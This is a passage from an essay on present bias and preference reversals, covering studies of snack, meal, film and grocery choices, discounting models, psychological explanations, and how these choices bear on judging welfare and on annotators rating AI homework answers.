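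This third study is the best evidence in this group that the time of ordering changes what people eat, because students agreed to take part before they knew when they would order. It measured calories, though, and a lunch with 100 fewer calories isn't always the should option, since a student with football practice that afternoon may be better off eating more.

### A canteen where meals did not get less healthy

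*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) reports a test closer to the Amsterdam snack experiment, but with whole meals. In late 2019, 73 students at a Bavarian college came to the canteen at the same time once a week for three weeks. At each of the first two visits, a student chose one lunch for that day and another for the following week from the full menu of about 25 dishes. A week later she chose again for that day, without a reminder of her earlier choice. The computer then selected one of her choices at random, and she received that meal free.

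Overall, the students' meals were no less healthy when chosen on the day than when chosen a week ahead. Fruit and vegetables made up 39% of the main dishes they chose a week ahead and 34% of those they chose on the day, but the share in desserts rose from 26% to 37%. Danzer and Zeidler suggest that people roughly track how healthy a meal is and make up for a heavier main dish with a lighter dessert.

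Main dishes showed the usual reversal towards unhealthy food, but desserts shifted the opposite way, so a researcher who had offered only one of them would have reported a different result depending on which it was. This is a problem for experiments in which people choose a single snack, because the researcher doesn't see what else they eat that day.

The result for whole meals is less precise than the paper suggests. Danzer and Zeidler estimate how much a dish's share of fruit and vegetables affects its chance of being chosen. The change in this effect between advance and immediate choices was −0.03 (standard error 0.13), so the data are compatible with anything from about −0.28 to +0.22. They say they could have detected a change as small as 0.036, which is hard to reconcile with that standard error. A shift as large as the one for main dishes (−0.89) is very unlikely for whole meals, but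 a modest one is still possible.

Hunger may also help explain why this result differs from the one in Amsterdam. The Bavarian students had agreed not to eat for two hours beforehand and were about equally hungry at both visits, so they chose next week's lunch while hungry, for a time when they would be hungry again. In Amsterdam, employees in the same position had the smallest drop in fruit choices, partly because so few of them chose fruit to begin with.

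### Prices as indirect evidence

If many customers are torn between should and want, sellers may set prices accordingly. In their survey of earlier field research, Milkman and colleagues describe a study of American magazines by Oster and Scott Morton. Relative to the newsstand price of a single copy, subscriptions cost more for worthy magazines than for tempting ones. This makes sense if people subscribe to a worthy magazine for the sake of their future selves, but need a low price at the newsstand to buy something they would have to read today.

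Wertenbroch compared 30 vices with 30 matching virtues in supermarkets and found steeper discounts on large packs of the vices. Someone who knows she'll finish whatever biscuits are in the house may prefer to pay more per biscuit for a small packet, so the shop has to offer her a better deal on the large one. But prices also depend on advertising revenue, storage and competition, and the researchers in these studies didn't observe the same person choosing both in advance and immediately.

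### Present bias for money, effort and food

Each of these studies measures something different, such as days, calories or cents. To compare people's impatience across studies, economists often estimate present bias as a factor, β (beta), that multiplies all later benefits and costs. A β of 1 means no present bias, while a β of 0.75 means anything later counts for three quarters of what it would count for now, on top of any steady discount for delay.

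Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies of this kind in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. They estimate that β is 0.94 for money, after correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results. For other rewards, they estimate 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) and found no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias for effort, such as doing a tedious task today or next week, was stronger than for money but weaker than for things like food.

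An earlier version of this analysis, with Wang as corresponding author, put β for money at 0.87 after a similar correction, so the estimate has since moved closer to no bias. This is not surprising, because a person who receives ten dollars today can save it, and a person who is due money next week can borrow against it. Experiments with money may therefore reveal little about when people want to enjoy things. Experiments with food may reveal more, because people will probably eat a warm lunch when they get it.

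The effect of reward type is less certain than these averages suggest. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, analysed 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date. They also found present bias on average, and the type of reward was the main source of differences between studies. But the gap between money and other rewards weakened after they corrected for modest selective reporting.

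Studies also disagree about whether people who are impatient about money are impatient about food. Danzer and Zeidler's students showed no present bias for money (their β was 1.02), and a student's choices about money did not predict her choices about food. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020) found strong present bias for both, and a moderate correlation between the two, in 697 Chinese high-school students from low-income families. The Chinese study had nearly ten times as many participants, so a modest correlation would have been much easier to detect. The students' ages and incomes, or the different foods, may also have mattered.

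### Why the snack results are so much larger

In the Amsterdam study, the share of employees choosing fruit fell by more than 30 percentage points, while the differences in the Quickflix results are one or two points. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is a change in how many people chose fruit and the second is a difference between two rates of reversal. For a fairer comparison, the table shows how often people in three studies changed their minds after first preferring the should option and after first preferring the want option.

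| Setting | Changed after preferring the should option | Changed after preferring the want option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks in Amsterdam workplaces | 71% | 5% | 66 points |
| Snacks in Dutch cafeterias | 27% | 8% | 19 points |
| Discs from Quickflix | 13.3% | 11.3% | 2 points |

The gap is still enormous, but some of it comes from how similar most pairs of films are. An apple and a Mars bar differ greatly, whereas the table includes customers who rented two thrillers in a row if one scored slightly higher. The effect of a sharper conflict might be estimated by extending the researchers' figure of 0.8 points per standard deviation to an extreme pair. *Kokoda Frontline* and *Alien vs. Predator* are nearly eight standard deviations apart, so the predicted rate of reversal would be about 18% with the documentary first and 6% with it second. That difference of 12 points is not far from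 the cafeteria result, but it is only a rough guide because it extends a straight line well beyond most of the data.

The Quickflix records also miss some reversals and include plans that people may not have cared about. In some pairs, the customer must have watched the first film before the second arrived, so she had no chance to reverse the order. Customers could also watch the discs they had at home in any order, so they had little reason to think hard about which of two films to put higher on their lists, whereas employees in Amsterdam who asked for an apple expected to get one.

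Even if people were equally present-biased in every study, they would reverse their choices more often where the two options were closely matched. In the invented example from the first section, the documentary gave its viewer 3 units on the evening and 5 afterwards, and the action film gave 6 and 1. With a β of 0.75, the documentary is worth 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.75 to her on the evening, and the action film is worth 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 6.75. She is torn between them, and if she were any more impatient she would switch to the action film. But if the documentary gave her 7 units afterwards instead of 5, she would keep to her plan unless her β were below 0.5. So a moderate present bias can change most choices on a menu designed to tempt people, but very few on a list of films that a customer has put together for herself.

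If people also reverse their preferences between AI answers, the same reasoning suggests that reversals would be rare overall but common for a few kinds of request, such as homework help the night before a deadline. A developer who looked only at the average across requests could easily miss them.

The groceries and the office lunches also differ from the snacks in that nobody was choosing for the present moment. In the film experiment, the first week of delay made far more difference than the second. If most of the change happens as soon as people stop choosing for right now, a study whose shortest delay is until the next day's delivery will miss most of it. The lunch studies fit this, since the effect was about 5% when the late group had to wait at least half an hour and about 10% when the food was ready. The comparison is loose, because one study used office workers who paid for their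 own lunches and the other used students who ate for free.

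## Why does delay favour the should option?

When people pick fruit for next week but chocolate for now, economists attribute the reversal to a kind of impatience that applies mainly to the present moment. Steady impatience can't explain it, because someone impatient enough to prefer chocolate today would also prefer it when ordering a week ahead. Psychologists have offered other explanations, which involve cravings, abstract thinking and guilt. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone chose between the two options without ever consuming either.

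### From steady impatience to present bias

Strotz proved that a person's plans stay consistent over time only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, taking off the same percentage for every year of delay. Suppose that in 1956 she decides how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. At a constant rate, 1958 might count for 90% as much as 1957. When 1957 arrives, 1958 still counts for 90% as much, so she has no reason to change the plan. If the rate varies with the length of the delay, the relative importance of the two years changes as they come closer, and she will generally want to revise the plan.

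In Read and van Leeuwen's numerical example, the should option gives 25 units of utility in the period when a person consumes it and 200 in the next. The want option gives 100 in each period.

First suppose that she is steadily impatient and halves the value of everything for each period of delay. If she chooses for now, the should option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the want option is worth 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the want option. If she chooses one period ahead, both totals halve, to 62.5 and 75, so even this strong impatience doesn't reverse her choice.

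Read and van Leeuwen use a different formula, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and Laibson later applied to individual choices:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility she gets now, u₁ is the utility she gets one period from now, and so on. The factor δ (delta) is the steady discount for each period of delay. The factor β is present bias, which applies once to all future utility, however far away it is. Read and van Leeuwen set β at 0.5 and δ at 1, which means no steady discount.

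| Kind of impatience | When she chooses | Should option | Want option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, halving each period | Now | 125 | 150 |
| Steady, halving each period | One period ahead | 62.5 | 75 |
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | Now | 125 | 150 |
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | One period ahead | 112.5 | 100 |

The two kinds of impatience give the same totals when she chooses for now. When she chooses one period ahead, present bias halves every benefit, because all of them are in the future. The want option loses the advantage of giving half its benefits immediately, and the should option has the higher total, 112.5 to 100.

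The same reasoning gives a general condition for a reversal. Let c be the immediate pleasure she gives up by taking the should option, and g the extra benefit she gets later. (If there is a steady discount, g is the benefit after applying it.) When she chooses for now, she takes the should option if βg is greater than c. When she chooses in advance, β applies to both sides and cancels out, so she takes the should option if g is greater than c. She therefore plans to take the should option and then switches when:

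β < c/g < 1

In the example, c is 75 and g is 100, so the ratio is 0.75. She reverses her choice with a β of 0.5, but would keep to her plan with a β of 0.8.

The condition implies that present bias never causes the opposite switch. Someone who chooses the want option in advance must have a c/g above 1, and therefore above β, so she will choose it again on the spot. The few Amsterdam employees who switched from chocolate to fruit must have had some other reason, such as a change of mood.

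The formula also implies that extra delay shouldn't matter once both options are in the future. In the film experiment, most of the shift towards highbrow films did come within the first week of delay. The smaller shift in the second week doesn't fit the formula, although it could be due to chance or a wish for variety. It is consistent with Strotz's more general account, which allows the discount rate to fall gradually with delay.

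The formula doesn't define how long the present lasts. If it lasts an hour, an office worker who orders at eleven for a one o'clock lunch is choosing for the future, but if it lasts a day, she is choosing for now. The formula also assumes that people give the present extra weight but doesn't explain why, whereas most of the rival accounts try to explain it.

### Cravings and other bodily states

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, attributes short-sighted choices to what he calls visceral factors: hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, strong emotions and drug cravings. These feel good or bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants particular things. Being in such a state crowds out a person's other goals. People who aren't in one underestimate how much it will affect them, which is the empathy gap that also appeared in Amsterdam.

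On this view, delay favours the should option because a person choosing for next week doesn't feel next week's craving. Present bias, a β below 1, applies to everything a person might enjoy now, whereas Loewenstein expects a hungry person to be short-sighted only about food, and only when some of it is available immediately. He would expect her to be as patient as anyone else when choosing between money now and money later, as long as she can't spend it on food, and when choosing between food tomorrow and food the day after.

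The evidence for Loewenstein's view is mixed. The Bavarian canteen study fits it, since the students' choices about money didn't predict their choices about food. The study of Chinese students fits it less well, because those who were impatient about money tended to be impatient about food too. This suggests that some people are generally more impatient, whatever they're craving.

A simple version of the theory has difficulty explaining the Amsterdam employees who had just eaten both times, because they gave up fruit without being hungry. Loewenstein could reply that people can have a craving without an empty stomach. He notes that the smell of a barbecue can make someone hungry, and the sight of a Mars bar may do the same to a person who has just had lunch. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure the craving separately from the choice.

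Loewenstein thinks giving in to such states is sometimes reasonable. A slightly sleepy person who leaves work early is probably making a good decision. At moderate strength, sleepiness leads to struggles over self-control, and people put the alarm clock on the other side of the room to make themselves get up. When sleepiness is strongest, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

### Two selves and the cost of restraint

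Some economists have built formal models of a want self and a should self. Milkman and colleagues mention two of the best known. In Thaler and Shefrin's model (1981), a far-sighted planner tries to control a doer who cares only about present pleasure. In Fudenberg and Levine's (2006), a patient long-run self can restrain an impulsive short-run self, but doing so takes effort or causes discomfort.

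The effort of restraint can produce reversals even in someone with no present bias. Without discounting, Read and van Leeuwen's should option is worth 225 and their want option 200. Suppose that resisting an available pleasure reduces an option's value by 0.4 units for every unit of pleasure she gives up. Taking the should option on the spot means giving up 75 units of immediate pleasure, which lowers its value by 30 to 195, so she takes the want option. When she chooses a week ahead, she has no immediate pleasure to resist, so the should option keeps its full value of 225 and she chooses it.

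This simple version of the model is equivalent to present bias. If restraint takes away γ (gamma) units of value for each unit of pleasure given up, she switches when c/g lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1, so a γ of 0.4 gives the same choices as a β of about 0.71. A researcher who saw only advance and immediate choices couldn't tell which model was right. But if restraint takes effort, anything else that takes effort at the same time could raise γ. With a γ of 0.2 instead of 0.4, restraint would take away only 15, and she would keep to the should option. A distraction that raised γ from 0.2 to 0.4 would therefore change her choice, even if she cared just as much about the future.

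Shiv and Fedorikhin, in *Heart and Mind in Conflict* (1999), describe an experiment that fits this prediction. They asked 165 students to memorise a number in one room and recall it in another. On the way, each student passed a cart with chocolate cake and fruit salad, and took a ticket for the one they wanted. The cake was chosen by 63% of the students remembering seven digits and 41% of those remembering two.

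Students with the longer number found the cake about as tempting, and about as good for them, as the others did. But they reported fewer thoughts about the choice and said feelings had influenced them more. Remembering the longer number apparently left their desire for cake unchanged but made them less likely to think about the consequences.

Other students saw photographs instead of the real snacks. For them, the length of the number made no clear difference. Cake was chosen by 42% of those given seven digits and 45% of those given two. In a second experiment, with 69 students and real snacks, the effect appeared only among people who described themselves as impulsive. Of these, 84% chose cake with the longer number and 40% with the shorter one. Among the rest, the shares were 38% and 37%.

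These results are weaker than the percentages make them look. Each group in the first experiment had about 40 students, so the gap between 63% and 41% is about nine people, and it only just reached statistical significance. More importantly, nobody was choosing for next week, so the experiment supports the idea that restraint takes mental effort but doesn't show that this is why delay matters. The photographs offer a possible link to delay, because students who saw them had no real cake in front of them, and someone ordering for next week usually doesn't either.

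In a follow-up, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked students who had chosen under mental load whether they wanted to change their minds. About 90% said no, whether they had picked the cake or the fruit salad. This counts against the idea that an impulsive self had overruled a wiser one, although the students answered immediately after choosing and may have been justifying their choice.

Milkman and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study by McClure, Laibson and others (2004), which found that some areas were especially active in decisions about immediate rewards, while others were equally active whatever the delay. This fits a two-system model but is weak evidence for one, because some part of the brain would presumably respond more strongly to immediate rewards even if a single system gave them extra weight.

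### Thinking about distant events in the abstract

Another explanation comes from construal level theory, which is associated with the social psychologists Trope and Liberman. According to this theory, people think about distant events in terms of their general purpose and about near events in terms of concrete details. In an example from Milkman and colleagues, someone thinking abstractly about a salad thinks of health and a longer life, while someone thinking concretely thinks of how it tastes and whether she will still be hungry afterwards. On this account, delay favours the should option because the option's benefits tend to be part of its purpose, while its drawbacks tend to be details.

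*Future lock-in* (Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) reports four experiments on choices about donations, public policy and self-improvement. People were more likely to support a should option if it would take effect in the distant future. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Beware Commitment* quotes a description of one of the experiments. Participants considered several programmes, including public policies, such as one on petrol prices, and personal plans, such as taking exercise. They rated how much they thought they should support each programme and how much they wanted to, and then said how strongly they would support or oppose it. Half believed that it would start as soon as possible, and half that it would start at a distant date, such as two years away. The second group was more supportive. For the petrol policy, differences in how abstractly people thought about it statistically accounted for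 the link between the delay and their support.

Present bias could also explain this result. If the policy starts immediately, drivers begin paying for it now, and those costs get full weight. If it starts in two years, β reduces the costs as well as the benefits. A driver could also sensibly prefer the delay because it gives them time to buy a smaller car or move closer to work.

The effect of Rogers and Bazerman's other method is harder to explain by present bias. They increased support by drawing people's attention to the future, without changing the choice itself. *To Think More Ethically, Stay Focused on the Future*, from the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership, describes a version in which everyone considered the same environmental policy, which had some costs for consumers. People who read a description that focused them on the future were more willing to accept those costs than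 people whose description focused them on the present. Since the timing of costs and benefits was the same for both groups, a fixed β would predict no difference. However, the future-focused description may have reminded people of the benefits, which come later, without making them think more abstractly.

Experiments on abstract thinking itself provide more direct evidence. Milkman and colleagues report that Fujita, Trope and others (2006) found people were more likely to favour should options when they thought about their choices abstractly. If that is right, delay is only one of several ways to produce the effect.

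The theory also implies that delay won't always favour the should option. Months before a holiday, people think of rest and adventure, but the day before they leave, they think of packing and airport queues. Because the pleasure is the holiday's purpose and the drawbacks are only details, delay should make the more enjoyable option look better. Present bias would have the same effect when the drawback comes before the pleasure, like packing, but not when it comes afterwards, like laundry.

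Letting people start later may not always lead them to accept more should options. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies, including Rogers and Bazerman's, offered people a single option, to begin either now or later. There are other ways to invite people to commit in advance, for example to saving for retirement, and they argue that the effects on take-up are more mixed than the earlier studies suggest.

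The blog post on Overcoming Bias proposes a more cynical reason for the pattern. It argues that distant choices are an easy way to look good to other people and to oneself because their downsides are far off, while immediate choices are often less visible and so more selfish. The post supports this with speculation about early human societies rather than an experiment. The explanation could be tested, since it predicts that the gap between choices for later and choices for now should shrink when nobody else will learn about either.

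### Promising to do better next time

The explanations so far treat each choice separately. Khan and Dhar, in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* (2007), argue that people also indulge now because they expect to behave better later, which makes them feel less guilty about the want option. Psychologists call this licensing, because a good deed, or even the intention to do one, serves as permission to indulge.

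In their first experiment, 80 students chose a free film rental for the coming weekend. Of those who thought this was their only choice, 57.5% took a lowbrow film, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again a week later. Under the β–δ formula, the second choice should make no difference to the first, since it doesn't change what either film offers this weekend.

Khan and Dhar then varied what people expected next. They offered 160 female students a large cookie or a plain fat-free yoghurt, and told some of the students what they would get the following week.

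| What she expected next week | Share choosing the cookie now |
|---|---|
| No further snack | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
| A yoghurt | 90% |
| A cookie | 42.5% |

The effect was clearly lopsided. Many people took the cookie if a yoghurt was coming, but people who expected a cookie next week were only slightly more likely to choose the yoghurt now. A wish for variety could explain the first result, but it should also have had a larger effect on the second group. With 40 women in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest wish for variety.

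Another experiment by Khan and Dhar, with magazines, is stronger evidence against the variety explanation because they also recorded the second choice. Among women who had known from the start that they would choose twice, 83% took a lowbrow magazine in the first week, compared with 53% of those who hadn't known. In the second week, 53% of the women who had known took a lowbrow magazine again, compared with 40% of the others. If they had only wanted variety, we would expect most of them to have taken a highbrow magazine that week.

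People also overestimated how often they would choose the should option. In a separate test with 66 women, 67% of those asked to predict next week's choice said they would take a highbrow magazine, but only 36% of those who made the choice a week later did. Strotz's theory covers people who don't foresee their own changes of plan, whom he called spendthrifts. Present bias can therefore explain the gap between prediction and behaviour if people don't know how biased they will be, but it can't explain why the prediction changes what they do today.

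Two further results support the idea that guilt is involved. Women who expected another choice between a cookie and a yoghurt said they would feel less guilty about taking the cookie now, while expecting an unrelated choice of film made no clear difference to their guilt or their choices. Khan and Dhar then removed the excuse that next week would be different by telling people that today's choice was the best guide to next week's. The share taking the cookie fell from 90% to 53%, close to the share when people had only one choice.

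Licensing can't fully explain reversals, because it depends on people expecting to choose the should option later and doesn't explain why they expect this. It also fits the Amsterdam study less well, since the researchers didn't promise employees another free snack after the second visit, though an employee could still tell herself that she would have an apple tomorrow.

### Someone who judges but doesn't consume

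The explanations make different predictions about people who choose for someone else. Suppose an annotator is comparing a hint and a full solution for a student's calculus problem, and she wants to pick whichever is better for the student.

If present bias is the reason for reversals, the annotator should choose as the student would in advance. The relief of having the solution tonight belongs to the student, so the annotator has no immediate pleasure of her own to overweight. She compares c with g directly and picks the hint whenever g is larger. Her choice shouldn't depend on whether the student needs the answer tonight or next month, as long as the benefits to the student are the same.

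Loewenstein's theory also predicts that the annotator will favour the hint, but for a less reassuring reason. He argues that people underestimate other people's visceral states as well as their own future ones. A well-rested annotator may not appreciate how tired and frustrated the student is, and so may underestimate c. Suppose the solution would give the student 110 units of relief tonight and the hint would give her 100 units of extra benefit later. The solution is then the better answer, but an annotator who estimates the relief at only 60 units will pick the hint.

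Licensing shouldn't affect the annotator, because she has no indulgence of her own to excuse. Nor should the effort of restraint, since she isn't giving up anything she wants. But Shiv and Fedorikhin's results suggest that people rely more on their first feelings when they are short of attention, so a hurried annotator might prefer the full solution because it is more satisfying to read. This is a guess, since the students in their study were choosing a snack for themselves.

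Abstract thinking could affect an annotator as much as a student, because the effect doesn't depend on the chooser being the one who receives the answer. If the annotator thinks of the request as a matter of education, she will favour the hint. If she pictures a student stuck on one line of algebra at eleven at night, she may favour the solution. On this account, a change in how the developer describes the student could change the annotator's choice, even if the benefits of both answers stayed the same. Rogers and Bazerman's policy experiments come closest to testing this, because their participants were judging a proposal rather than choosing a snack, but many of them would have had to pay for the petrol themselves and so had a personal stake in the outcome.

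## Which of the two choices shows what a person prefers?

An annotator who wants to pick the better answer for a student has a problem if the student would choose the hint in September and the full solution in November. Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They usually rely on the advance choice, because present bias doesn't affect it. But the immediate choice may be better evidence, because the person making it knows how hungry or tired she is. A more cautious view is that a choice shows what a person prefers only if she would make it both in advance and in the moment.

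The best evidence on this question comes from grocery deliveries that Sadoff and colleagues ran in Chicago and Los Angeles. The same people ordered food in advance, had a chance to change it at the door, and later said whether they wanted that chance again.

### What customers ordered and what they swapped

The 389 customers shopped at groceries in two low-income neighbourhoods. The shops presented the deliveries as a promotion, so the customers didn't know at the time that they were in an experiment. Each customer chose ten dollars' worth of free food from the list, with every item counted as one dollar. In Los Angeles, the delivery person offered all twenty foods as possible swaps. In Chicago, the delivery person offered only four, which the researchers picked using the customer's own ratings.

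At the first delivery, 38% of customers in Chicago and 39% in Los Angeles swapped at least one item. Half of the Los Angeles customers got another chance at their second delivery, and by then 46% of all customers had made a swap. In total, customers could change 474 orders and changed 203 of them. In 91 of the changed orders, the balance between snacks and fruit and vegetables stayed the same. In 96 of the other 112, the customer ended up with less fruit and vegetables.

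The shift was lopsided but small. On average across all the orders, a ten-item basket lost about a fifth of an item of fruit or vegetables and gained about 60 calories, or roughly 2%. The shift may have been small because customers weren't going to eat the food right away. In Los Angeles, they said they ate most of it within three days, so at the door many of them were choosing for tomorrow or the day after.

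### The case for the advance choice

In a 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who must choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. If asked on 1 February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April itself, most people would put the work off. They would presumably have chosen the seven hours in January and March too, so the wish to wait appears only when the work is due that day. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that our "long-run selves" don't appreciate such behaviour.

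On this view, the best option for a person is the one she would choose if she had no present bias. Economists call this the long-run criterion. An advance choice reveals that option directly, since β cancels out.

The criterion assumes that the extra weight people give to the present is a mistake. Sadoff and colleagues note that this is the usual justification, but they call the practice "simply tradition". The criterion also assumes that present bias causes the reversals, but *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) describes its model as useful rather than correct. If people instead reverse their choices because they misjudged how hungry they would be, the advance choice is the mistaken one.

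Critics also object that the criterion is unfair to a person's later selves, who have to carry out a plan they no longer like. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, reply that the conflict between selves can disappear when someone makes enough choices over time. They work out when a plan that is best for the first self also passes a test that takes every later self into account, and find that as few as three selves can be enough, depending on the situation.

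As an invented example, suppose a woman chooses between fruit and chocolate every day. Choosing fruit means giving up 75 units of pleasure that day for 100 units of benefit the next day. Her β is 0.5, so she counts anything after today at half its value. Fruit today is a loss of 25 to her, because the 100 units count as only 50. Fruit on any later day is a gain of 12.5 to her, because she halves both amounts. If she compares four days of fruit with four days of chocolate, the three later days add up to a gain of 37.5, which outweighs today's loss. On each later day she will still prefer the four days of fruit, because by then she is also enjoying the benefit of the previous day's fruit.

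She would most like chocolate today and fruit on all the other days, and she will feel the same way every morning. So the argument supports a rule that covers many days, but it doesn't show that her advance choice is right on any single day. A student with calculus homework every week until June may be in this position, if hints help her more than solutions. The grocery customers weren't in this position, because each choice covered only one delivery. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that advance and immediate preferences might differ much less for a longer commitment.

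### Who gave up the chance to swap?

If people regard their later choices as mistakes, they should sometimes be willing to give up the chance to make them, which economists call commitment. Laibson (2018) distinguishes sophisticated people, who know they will still be present-biased next week, from naive people, who believe they will carry out their patient plans. A naive smoker expects to quit next week even though she has failed for years. She sees no reason to commit herself because she doesn't expect to be tempted.

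Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers whether they wanted the option to make swaps again. About half (53%) gave it up at least once, but people who had made swaps before were less likely to do so (44%) than those who hadn't (60%). The table shows the same pattern in both cities.

| City | Gave up swaps, of those who kept their first order | Gave up swaps, of those who changed their first order |
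|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 40% | 22% |
| Los Angeles | 90% | 59% |

Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. That would explain the pattern, but a simpler explanation would also fit. A customer who kept her first order had no use for swaps, so she lost nothing by giving them up. A customer who changed her order might have wanted the chance to swap again because she was happy with the result.

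For further evidence, the researchers had customers in Los Angeles rate how much they liked each food and how often they should eat it. Fruit and vegetables carried less weight in the liking ratings than in the "should" ratings. Sadoff and colleagues say this gap was smaller among people who had made swaps, which they interpret as a sign that these people were less aware of a conflict. But their estimates point slightly the other way, since the weight was 48% lower in the liking ratings for people who had made swaps and 39% lower for people who hadn't. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the ratings don't show whether the people who made swaps were unaware of a problem or simply content.

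Customers who changed an order and later gave up the chance to do so again come closest to rejecting their own immediate choices. They account for 87 of the 474 orders, or 18%. But they gave up that chance before the delivery, so someone who trusts immediate choices could say this was just another advance choice. A fairer test would also ask people, after they had eaten the food, whether they were glad they could swap.

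The wording and timing of the question may have mattered too. In Chicago, the researchers phoned a few days before the delivery and asked whether to bring extra items, so some people may have said no to save the delivery person trouble. Only 33% of the Chicago customers gave up the swaps. In Los Angeles, the researchers asked right after customers ordered and said that either answer was fine, and 78% gave up swaps at least once. Perhaps people are more willing to commit when the temptation is further off, but the two groups of customers also differed in other ways.

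Earlier experiments found a weak relationship in the opposite direction: people who reversed their choices were slightly more likely to want commitment. In most of those studies, people knew they were taking part in research. The relationship may also be different for food than for work or savings. In either case, many people with inconsistent choices don't ask for commitment, and many others ask for it without needing it.

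### The case for the immediate choice

A customer at the door can see the tomatoes, and she knows what is left in the kitchen and whether she feels like cooking. A week earlier she could only guess at these things, so her order was partly a forecast. When a forecast conflicts with what actually happens, we normally trust what happens.

If new information explains the swaps, people whose circumstances had changed should have made more of them. Sadoff and colleagues found little sign of this in Los Angeles. Customers were hardly more likely to make swaps if they had become very hungry since ordering (the correlation was 0.07), had more children with them at the door, or had become less able to afford food. With about 170 people, the study could have missed modest effects, and nobody measured whether customers had stopped liking a food they ordered. But the most obvious kinds of new information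 don't seem to explain many of the swaps.

The person who makes the swap has to live with it, as a defender of immediate choices might add, but she lives with it long after the moment of choice. At the door she can judge better than before how a cake will taste tonight, but not what a year of cakes will do to her health. Similarly, a student working at eleven at night knows exactly how tired she is, but little more about June's exam than she did in September. People choosing immediately know more about the immediate benefits and drawbacks, which present bias would also lead them to overweight.

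### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, try to avoid favouring either choice. On their definition, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a customer can pick two of four foods: an apple, a doughnut, carrots and crisps. She orders the apple and the carrots, then swaps the carrots for the crisps at the door. She took the apple and left the doughnut both times, so the apple is better for her than the doughnut. We can't tell from her choices whether carrots are better for her than crisps.

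Under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people choose. In a later article, Bernheim explains that the approach defines welfare directly by people's choices, without trying to measure well-being or infer their underlying aims.

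Because of this caution, the definition can't rank any pair of options on which someone reverses her choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept this limit and say that the definition can be refined. For example, an economist could ignore a choice that someone made on false information. But if she ignored immediate choices because of present bias, she would be using the long-run criterion again and would have to defend it.

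Sadoff and colleagues also used a statistical model. They assumed that a food's value to a customer depends on whether it is a fruit or vegetable and on how much fat, carbohydrate and protein it contains. From the foods each customer took and left, they estimated how much weight she gave each feature, and so how much any basket was worth to her. They made separate estimates from her order, from her basket after swaps, and from only the foods she hadn't swapped in or out.

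In the example with four foods, this third estimate is based on the apple and the doughnut. The customer took the apple and left the doughnut both times, which suggests that she values fruit and vegetables. The model therefore ranks the carrots above the crisps and counts her swap as a loss. If she had taken the doughnut and left the apple both times, the same swap would count as a gain.

The median change to an order lowered the basket's value by 4.4% under the weights from the original orders, but raised it by 5.5% under the weights from the choices at the door. The estimate based on the foods that stayed the same was almost evenly split, with 102 of the 203 changes rated as losses and 101 as gains. All three estimates agreed that the change was a loss in 69 cases and a gain in 66. In the other 68 cases, the estimates from the order and the choice at the door disagreed, and the estimate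 from the unchanged foods matched each of them exactly half the time.

The weights estimated from a customer's own order can count her swap as a gain because the model fits them to the whole basket. If she orders mostly cakes and one cabbage, then swaps the cabbage for another cake, the new cake fits the rest of her order better than the cabbage did.

The researchers used the same estimates to predict the effects of three policies. The table gives the percentage of orders for which the customer would be better or worse off than if she were free to make swaps.

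| Policy | Judged by orders | Judged by choices at the door | Judged by unchanged foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment | 12% better, 6% worse | 7% better, 11% worse | 10% better, 9% worse |
| Make everyone keep their order | 29% better, 14% worse | 15% better, 28% worse | 22% better, 21% worse |
| Make only some people keep their order | 21% better, 0.2% worse | 15% better, 7% worse | 22% better, 0% worse |

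Offering commitment has little effect under any of the three measures, because most of the people who accept it wouldn't have swapped anyway. Making everyone keep their order has a larger effect, but whether it helps more people than it harms depends on which choices you think show what people prefer.

The third policy applies only to customers whose swaps count as losses when judged by the foods they left unchanged. It can't harm anyone by that measure, because the researchers used that measure to choose the customers. Even when judged by the choices at the door, the policy helps more people than it harms. But the researchers tested it on the same baskets they used to choose the customers, so it might do less well with new orders.

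The estimates are probably too rough for the even split to show that orders and swaps are right equally often. The model infers each person's tastes from a single selection out of twenty foods. For 29 of the 203 changed orders, it gave the original order a negative value, which taken literally means that the customer would have preferred no food at all. The model also can't represent a wish for variety, although someone with six kinds of fruit and vegetables in her basket might reasonably want some crisps. In a separate check, the researchers allowed for people wanting a mix of healthy and unhealthy food. The median reversal was then worth about a fifth of one item, and it was again a loss by one standard and a gain by the other.

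### Are plans too easy to make?

Planning to eat carrots takes no effort, so an advance choice may be weak evidence of what someone is willing to do. This is a good reason to distrust New Year's resolutions, but a weaker reason to distrust the first grocery order. Customers didn't know they would be able to change it, so as far as they knew, they would get what they asked for.

Among the 85 Los Angeles customers who got a second chance to make swaps before any offer of commitment, 40% changed their first order and 67% changed their second. Sadoff and colleagues found no clear explanation for the rise. Perhaps some customers had begun to treat their advance orders as provisional. If so, an advance choice deserves more weight when the person expects to be held to it.

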